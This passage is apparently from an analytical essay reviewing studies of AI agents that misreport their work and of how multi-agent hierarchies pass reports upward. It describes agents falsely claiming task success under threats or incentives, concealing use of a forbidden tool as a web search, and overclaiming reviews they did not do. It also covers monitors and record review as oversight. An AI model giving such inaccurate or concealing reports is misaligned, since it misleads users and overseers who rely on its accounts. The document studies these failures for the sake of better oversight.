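If an agent's reports changed with their likely effect on the reader, that would be evidence of intent. For example, if an agent stopped claiming success once it learned that the user could see the whole record, it would be reasonable to say that it had been trying to mislead. Without such evidence, calling the mismatch between report and record "deception" describes it but doesn't explain it. The user is misled either way, but the remedy differs, because clearer error messages would help an agent that had overlooked a failure but would do little about one that was hiding it.

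### Threats, rewards and orders

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *DECEPEVAL*. They counted a report as deceptive only if the agent had received the contrary facts before writing it, and they excluded ordinary errors. Another language model judged the reports without inferring hidden intentions, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

The benchmark contains 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a passage meant to induce deception. Borrowing from theories of human fraud, Xu and colleagues used four kinds of inducement: pressure, incentives, opportunities to escape checking, and conflicts between goals. They tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Average rates of deception rose sharply in all three groups of tasks:

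| Kind of task | Plain version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with several stages | 31% | 87% |

In one example of pressure, an editor warns that missing a deadline will mean failure and possible replacement. In the tool-use tasks, pressure increased deception in every model, though for seven of the nine it had less effect than any other inducement. Incentives had the largest effect in eight. In the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's deception rate under pressure was about 73 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash's, so it must have been at least about 73 percent, compared with 22 percent in the plain version. Xu and colleagues group threats of replacement with deadlines and other penalties, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the threat.

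Some of the passages added to threaten agents also contain orders, so an agent that conceals more under threat may be trying to obey, even though it seems to behave like an employee protecting their job. In one task, an agent has to revoke a leaked credential and verify that the revocation worked. The added passage describes an emergency and says to mark the ticket as completed. An agent using DeepSeek V4-Flash failed to revoke the credential. Its report recorded the failed access and the missing verification but gave the final status as "completed", a contradiction that anyone reading the whole report could have seen. This looks at least as much like an attempt to obey conflicting orders as an attempt to hide a failure.

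The opportunity example has a similar problem. It tells the agent that users can't review the files, but also tells it to "just return the download location". A cleaner test would change what the user can check without suggesting what to report.

Adding more inducements also reduced deception, which the career view doesn't predict. Xu and colleagues started with tool-use tasks that offered Claude Opus 5 an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Deception fell from 58.7 percent with one inducement to 19.3 percent with all four, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2 to 57 percent. Someone weighing gains against risks should have had more reason to deceive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the combined passages made the manipulation more obvious and so triggered the model's training to refuse.

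### Rewards for looking successful

Training could give an agent much the same habits that a career gives an employee. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends only on a final report, a false claim of success can score higher than an admission of failure.

An agent in training can face a calculation similar to that of the team lead who hid the cracks. Suppose an honest report of failure scores 0.3, while a false claim of success scores 1 if the scorer believes it and 0 otherwise. If the scorer catches 20 percent of false claims, they score 0.8 on average, and training makes them more common. Honest reports score higher only if the scorer catches more than 70 percent of false claims.

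Scorers may catch too few false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models acting as judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that an agent has finished its task. Developers who used such judges in training would reward these messages. The paper also compared agents' claims about everyday app tasks with database records of what they had done. Among agents designed to signal completion, 75.8 percent of failures came with a false claim of success.

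Evidence that reward training causes concealment is mixed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small models to answer questions correctly while a forbidden tool gave access to the answers. The models hardly ever used the tool before training but used it almost every time afterward, and in 5 to 15 percent of cases they presented what it returned as the result of an ordinary web search. This doesn't show that training made the models more inclined to conceal, because they had almost nothing to conceal before. In separate role-playing tasks, the same kind of training reduced deception in two of the three models.

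*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that deception did not clearly increase after training that rewarded outcomes, or even after training that rewarded deception directly. The training was small in scale, so a larger effect could still appear in a commercial model. But the result counts against the idea that a little reward for success is enough to make an agent deceptive.

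Researchers could isolate the effect of past rewards by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, some of them impossible. They would score one copy on its final reports alone and the other on its reports and the record of its actions. If past rewards cause concealment, the first copy should hide more failures when both are given broken tools they haven't seen before. Li and colleagues came close to this test by adding a monitor that read the full record and penalized deception, which reduced deception in the role-playing tasks to below 10 percent in all three models. This doesn't show that past rewards caused the deception, however, because a penalty can also remove a behavior that another part of training produced.

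### Past rewards and expected ones

The team lead in the career model softens his report because of what he expects to happen next. An agent shaped by past rewards doesn't need such an expectation, because training has already made certain reports more likely, and the agent may produce them even if nobody will score them. It resembles an employee who stays silent out of a habit learned under an earlier boss.

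An agent that anticipates rewards should change its report when the consequences change. It wouldn't need a career to do this, only a goal that its report could advance, such as avoiding further training that would alter it. Researchers could test for anticipation by varying only the consequences of a truthful or false report while keeping the model and task the same. Xu and colleagues varied the consequences, but some of their passages also told agents what to report. Even a test that varied only the consequences would need unfamiliar ones, because training might already have taught the model to claim success whenever an instruction sounds urgent.

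Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe, shows how past rewards could produce a yes man. People who compare the AI's answers during training, like the firm in Prendergast's model, often can't check whether the answers are true, and they may prefer ones that match their own views. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Sharma and others (2024) that linked sycophancy to training on such preferences.

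In Prendergast's model, a worker agrees with the manager to earn a bonus. An AI system gets no bonus for its current answer, but training could leave it with the same rule of moving its answer toward what the listener seems to think. It would then distort its reports without expecting to gain anything.

Users normally expect an assigned task to be possible, so a sycophantic agent and one that simply learned to claim success would both report success. A researcher could tell them apart by having the user say that she expects the file to be broken. The sycophantic agent should then readily report a failure, perhaps even when the file opens normally, while the other should still claim success. None of these studies made this comparison. Guo and colleagues did remove hints about what a requested document contained, and the rate of invented files changed by less than four percentage points, but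 the user still expected to receive a document.

### Learning from people's reports

A model may also write rosy reports because people do. Language models first learn by predicting the next words in huge amounts of text, before anyone scores their answers. People publish far more accounts of finished work than of failed attempts. A model that has learned what a report usually looks like might fill in a dose where one is expected, even if it found none and has no incentive to hide that.

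If this is right, agents are a poor test of whether careers matter. The people who wrote the training text had careers, and many presumably disliked giving bad news. A model could copy reports shaped by career caution or the mum effect without having either. It might also cover up mistakes when threatened with dismissal because people in its training text often do.

Little direct evidence supports this explanation. In the study that found no clear effect from rewards alone, only one kind of training clearly changed the deception rate. It combined a reward for outcomes with practice on example dialogues chosen to encourage honesty, and it lowered the rate from 51 to 40 percent. This suggests that examples can influence how honest a model is, but it doesn't show that examples originally made the model deceptive.

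A direct test would use a model that has only learned to predict text. Researchers would give it the record of a failed task, have it write the closing report, and compare that report with one the same model wrote after its later training. If the early version concealed as many failures, imitation would be enough to explain the concealment. The comparison by Li and colleagues can't settle this because at least one of their models had been trained to follow instructions before the experiment began. None of the studies here ran this test.

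### Failures that the agent missed

Sethi and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents sometimes don't notice a failure. They wrote 1,024 requests for values that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance or the number of items in stock. The agent had to call the tool, which never returned a usable value. Their main analysis covers the 688 requests that the tool should have been able to answer.

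With instructions typical of a commercial product, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 14.1 percent of cases, either giving a value the tool hadn't supplied or making up a reason for not giving one. When the tool returned an error message, the rate was zero. When the tool signaled success but returned unusable data, the rate ranged from 3.5 percent when the reply broke off early to 45.3 percent when the word "REDACTED" replaced the value.

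An agent that wanted to hide failures would presumably also hide the ones it had been told about. In addition, some answers that were counted as dishonest concealed very little. For example, repeating garbled symbols as someone's bank balance was counted, although few users would mistake them for a real balance.

Failure to notice can't explain every case. The broken reading tools in Guo and colleagues' experiment and the failing tools in DecepEval returned error messages. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests only how an agent reports a failure that is already visible, and it also found false claims of success. Sethi and colleagues may have seen no such claims after an error because their agent had one tool and one value to report. Guo and colleagues' agents had other places to look, and often a list of answers to choose from.

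An agent may also lose track of an error during a longer task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Some reports claimed a complete review, contradicting the agent's own record, while others didn't mention the gap. Evidently, an agent doesn't always use the facts in its record when it writes its report.

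Agents may also mistakenly treat a task as finished when someone else still has to finish it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Both changes were made at once, so either could have caused the increase. The manager who misread "under review" in the story of the cracked parts made a similar mistake.

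A researcher could test whether an agent knows that it failed by letting it write its report and then asking it, from the same record, which steps had failed. If the agent names a failure that it left out of its report, it didn't simply miss it. Sethi and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the agent had to state, before answering, whether it had retrieved a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent, so the model could recognize almost all of these failures when it had to. Because the requirement came before the answer, it may have prompted a check that the agent would otherwise have skipped, or given it a place to report what it had already recognized. Asking only after the report would separate these possibilities, but neither Sethi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues did so.

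## Whether layers, authority and direct access work alike in agent hierarchies

An orchestrator has to act on a subagent's report whether the subagent hid a failure or missed it. In human hierarchies, handovers, limits on how much one reader can take in, and rules about who decides can distort reports even when nobody has a motive to distort them. Agent hierarchies have all three, but their workers also leave records that anyone can open.

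### Dividing work among agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and the system pooled their results. Centralized teams had an orchestrator, decentralized teams talked as equals, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let agents talk as equals. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each.

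On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, an orchestrator with subagents did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the ones before, every kind of multi-agent team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one place, while a team has to compress what it learns into messages and divide the computing budget. Adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already got more than 45 percent of a task right, so better models may need fewer layers.

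Errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestrators catching mistakes before combining the results. This supports Marris and Mueller's view that a layer can repair what it receives, though a 4.4-fold increase is still large. The comparison doesn't show what a second or third layer of orchestrators would add or lose, which Williamson's formula addresses.

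### The right to send work back

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tried to isolate the effect of a manager's authority. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote market reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. A hierarchical team and a flat team, with the same models in the same roles, each wrote one report per laptop. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject any agent's work and order a revision, at most twice per report, while in the flat team it could only comment.

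Five language models graded the reports and rated the flat teams' reports higher for usefulness, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62, and slightly higher for clarity. The hierarchical teams processed 51.5 percent more text than the flat teams.

The gap in hedging seems to come from the revisions. The hierarchical writers' first drafts contained about as many hedging words, such as "may" and "could", as the flat teams' reports. When a manager sent work back, the second draft had about two more hedges per 1,000 words than the first. The median revised draft kept 88 percent of the earlier text, so the writers mostly left their analysis alone and softened its claims.

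An employee might do the same under a demanding boss, but a writer that ignored the order would have faced no consequences. Agachan and colleagues think training has taught models to comply with criticism, even when it gives them no new information. But the extra hedges may not be distortion, since a first draft can be too confident and nobody checked whether the writers' conclusions about the laptops were right. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's relay chains, hedges were among the first things to disappear, so agents don't generally tend to add them.

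The hierarchical and flat teams also differed in more than authority. Flat teams never revised anything, so the experiment does not show whether a polite request to revise from an equal would have produced the same hedging as an order. The hierarchical manager read the team's whole shared record, while the flat manager reviewed only the latest piece of work.

The difference in quality may be too small for readers to notice. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written them. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 comparisons that didn't end in a tie. One rater chose it in 14 of 20 comparisons and the other in 7 of 19.

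### Company-style and self-organizing teams

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found a clearer advantage for hierarchy. They organized agents like a company, with one layer that plans the work, a second that drafts and reviews an answer, and a third that issues the final version. In the flat teams, the same kinds of agent discussed the question as equals for up to three rounds. These are the scores out of 100, first for the flat team and then for the company-style one:

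| Task | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require combining several facts | 50.3 → 69.0 | 48.4 → 57.6 | 14.6 → 32.6 |
| Reasoning about long stories | 62.5 → 64.8 | 69.0 → 59.5 | 37.4 → 34.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 28.8 → 63.4 | 31.1 → 63.1 | 28.2 → 44.8 |

Some of the reading questions have no answer in the text, and the correct response is to say so. Flat teams did this for at most 3 percent of such questions, and company-style teams for 19 to 37 percent. Separate checking may therefore make agents more likely to report that they found no answer, although even the company-style teams usually gave one.

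The company-style teams also processed 46 to 79 percent less text than the flat ones. That difference is due as much to the flat teams, which resembled a long meeting, as to hierarchy. The layers are also stages of a workflow. The planners set up the work and a different layer issues the answer, so findings don't have to go back up to the planners before anyone can use them. The experiment is better evidence for dividing up roles than for sending reports through several layers.

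Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked at the same time. In the other, agents worked in sequence. Each saw all the work earlier agents had finished, and chose its own role or stayed out. With 16 agents on complex business tasks, the sequential arrangement scored 12 to 14 percent higher for all three models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875 against 0.767 on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

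This is weak evidence against structure itself. In a smaller trial, agents that made all their decisions on their own scored 0.503, well below the 0.640 scored by a team with a coordinator. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of authority from that of information, because the coordinator's workers couldn't see each other's results. A coordinator that passed finished work from one agent to the next might have done just as well.

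Dochkina argues that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. In one test, GLM-5 scored 0.519 when it chose its role and 0.574 with fixed roles, while Claude did slightly better when it chose. But GLM-5 also did better working in sequence than under a coordinator, so even a model that does better with fixed roles may not benefit from a coordinator.

The three experiments disagree partly because they used different tasks. A reviewer can check a short answer against the text it came from and reject it if it is wrong. But 85 of the 86 laptop reports listed every specification correctly, so the managers had almost no factual errors of that kind to catch and could otherwise only ask for better writing or analysis. The models differed too, but their strength doesn't explain the pattern. Llama, the weakest of the three in the company-style experiment, did better with hierarchy on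 two tasks and worse on the third.

How the researchers judged quality also matters. Wang, Shen and colleagues compared answers with an answer key, while the other two studies used language models as judges, which may share a bias toward confident or thorough prose. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the benefits of a manager's authority outweigh its drawbacks only when the manager can verify something. That rule fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by giving only some managers a way to verify the work.

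### Who decides when nobody can read everything

An orchestrator normally has formal authority, since it can accept, reject or ignore what a subagent recommends, but its real authority depends on how much it can read. Suppose ten subagents each investigate one possible cause of a software fault, and each leaves a 100,000-word record and writes a 300-word report. If the orchestrator can read 200,000 words, it can read at most two of the records. It still chooses the repair, but for at least eight of the ten causes it must rely on the reports alone. If one report is wrong and the orchestrator picks two records at random, it has a 20 percent chance of picking the one that would reveal the mistake.

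This is Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior in another setting, but that is an inference from their model, because none of these experiments measured how often an orchestrator's decision simply follows a report. The laptop teams provide weak evidence at most. The managers' instructions gave them "absolute authority" to send back bad work, yet the writers kept most of what they had written, though the managers may have asked only for small changes.

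In the model, subordinates work harder under an overloaded superior, but this probably doesn't carry over to agents. A subagent doesn't obviously have a favorite project, and it may not know whether anyone will check its work. If its effort doesn't depend on how likely it is to be checked, the orchestrator gains nothing from being overloaded and should check as much as its budget allows. Training could create this dependence by teaching agents to leave work undone when a reviewer is likely to finish it.

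Researchers could measure real authority by giving orchestrators the same ten records with reports that recommend different repairs, then counting how often the chosen repair changes with the report. Repeating the test with enough room to read every record would show how much of the reports' influence comes from overload.

### Opening the full record

Direct access is much easier to arrange with agents than with people. An orchestrator or a user can open a subagent's record without asking it to speak up, and the subagent has no job to lose. In Friebel and Raith's model, middle managers have a reason to hire weak subordinates to protect their own positions. An intermediate agent lacks that reason because it doesn't compete with its subagents for its position. Developers could bring back some of the distortion if they trained agents on what they found in the records, since agents might then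 learn to leave records that look good.

However, a model that can read a record may still miss what matters in it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, using 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In each session, the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as a cleanup step that could delete saved data. They gave eight recent models the record up to the objection and asked them to identify the decision that needed checking. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.42.

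The models then received the same record after ordinary software had grouped it into requests, the actions that followed and the agent's responses, and had separated the current task from earlier ones. No language model rewrote anything, so this added no retelling. Scores rose for seven of the eight models, but the average reached only 0.47. The scores may understate what the models noticed, since the target was the one decision the user had complained about and a model could have flagged a different problem. Even so, access to the complete record didn't ensure that a reader found the important part.

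People also have trouble checking agents' records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 paper on the summaries agents write, reviews several studies of how people read these records. In three of them, participants found basic records cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, which could make oversight worse if they stopped looking sooner. In another study, seventeen developers described using spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review.

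*Atlas* (2026) points out that a log lists an agent's choices in order without showing how they are related. It recommends a branching display of the options the agent pursued, rejected or postponed, with links to the results. Such a display may help readers see, for example, that an agent dropped a failing test early on and built everything afterward without it.

Another approach keeps the layers but lets readers bypass them. In the system described in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the raw messages from a set of tasks can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. One agent writes an analysis of each task, and the system combines the analyses into an overview. The original messages stay available as files, so another agent can start with the overview and check any claim against its source. This is like attaching the technician's note to every summary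 of the cracked parts, though a reader who sees "testing is on track" in a summary has little reason to open the note.

### Whether to copy human organizations at all

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) argues that developers should borrow more from human institutions. Audits and blind peer review exist because individuals make mistakes and have their own interests, and these checks can produce reliable results without making each person reliable. Waites thinks agents need such structures for much the same reason, since each can attend to only a limited amount of text.

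His system for writing documents has a composer, which drafts a text from sources, a corroborator, which compares the draft with them, and a critic, which judges the argument without seeing the sources. Unlike a human reviewer, who might look up something she has promised to ignore, the critic has no software function for opening the source files. Restricting access can be useful too, because a critic that knows good evidence exists may overlook a draft's failure to present it.

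In one case, a user asked for a summary of the main themes of a body of research but supplied only a list of search results. The composer agent first invented themes, and the corroborator agent rejected the draft. A later draft only listed the papers, and the critic gave it 28 out of 100 even though it was accurate. The composer then refused to invent anything and proposed four alternatives, and this draft scored 85. Although the agents had no careers, the scores still made honesty the best way to get a draft accepted.

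The wider evidence is weaker than it looks. Over 474 tasks, the corroborator flagged 52 percent of the documents it checked as containing at least one unsupported claim. Waites takes the nearly even split as a sign of genuine quality control, but random judgments would produce a similar split. Scores rose by an average of 25 points between first and last drafts, partly because the system kept sending drafts back until they reached 85. Waites acknowledges making no controlled comparison. The system also wrote the paper about itself, under his direction, and read theories of institutional design while doing so.

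Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, argue against copying human organizations. They think software teams divide work into small, separate parts mainly because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Language models can take in far more text, but they remember nothing from earlier work unless someone supplies it. Human hierarchies rely on such memory. For example, when a manager asks for something that contradicts a past decision, an experienced developer remembers the decision and objects.

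They call a hierarchy of agents without this memory a "phantom bureaucracy". In their example, each agent does its job, but the result is a feature that nobody wanted. An agent acting as product manager turns a user's vague request into a detailed specification, the developer agent builds the feature flawlessly, and the testing agent confirms that it matches the specification.

The example is imaginary, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues report no experiment. Giving the testing agent the user's original request as well as the specification is a simple remedy. Human memory is also a less dependable safeguard than they suggest, since Thiokol's engineers knew what worried them about the launch and still fell silent when Reinartz asked for objections. Wang, Jiang and colleagues accept that roles modeled on a company can help people understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. But they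 object to using the same roles for the agents' internal work, where they would prefer a shared store of files that records past decisions.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether agents share the human limits that made hierarchies useful. The planning results support Wang and Jiang, because splitting a task that one agent could follow as a whole made performance worse. But in the coding sessions, models missed what mattered even with the whole record in front of them, which supports Waites. The question of memory is easier to settle, since developers can give agents a lasting record of past decisions. Waites's system already stores documents from earlier projects, though he hasn't tested whether this improves the writing. He proposes comparing his team with a single agent that does all the work. Two more versions of the team could be added, one in which the critic can read the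 sources and one in which no agent can consult earlier projects. These would show whether restricted access and shared memory each make a difference.
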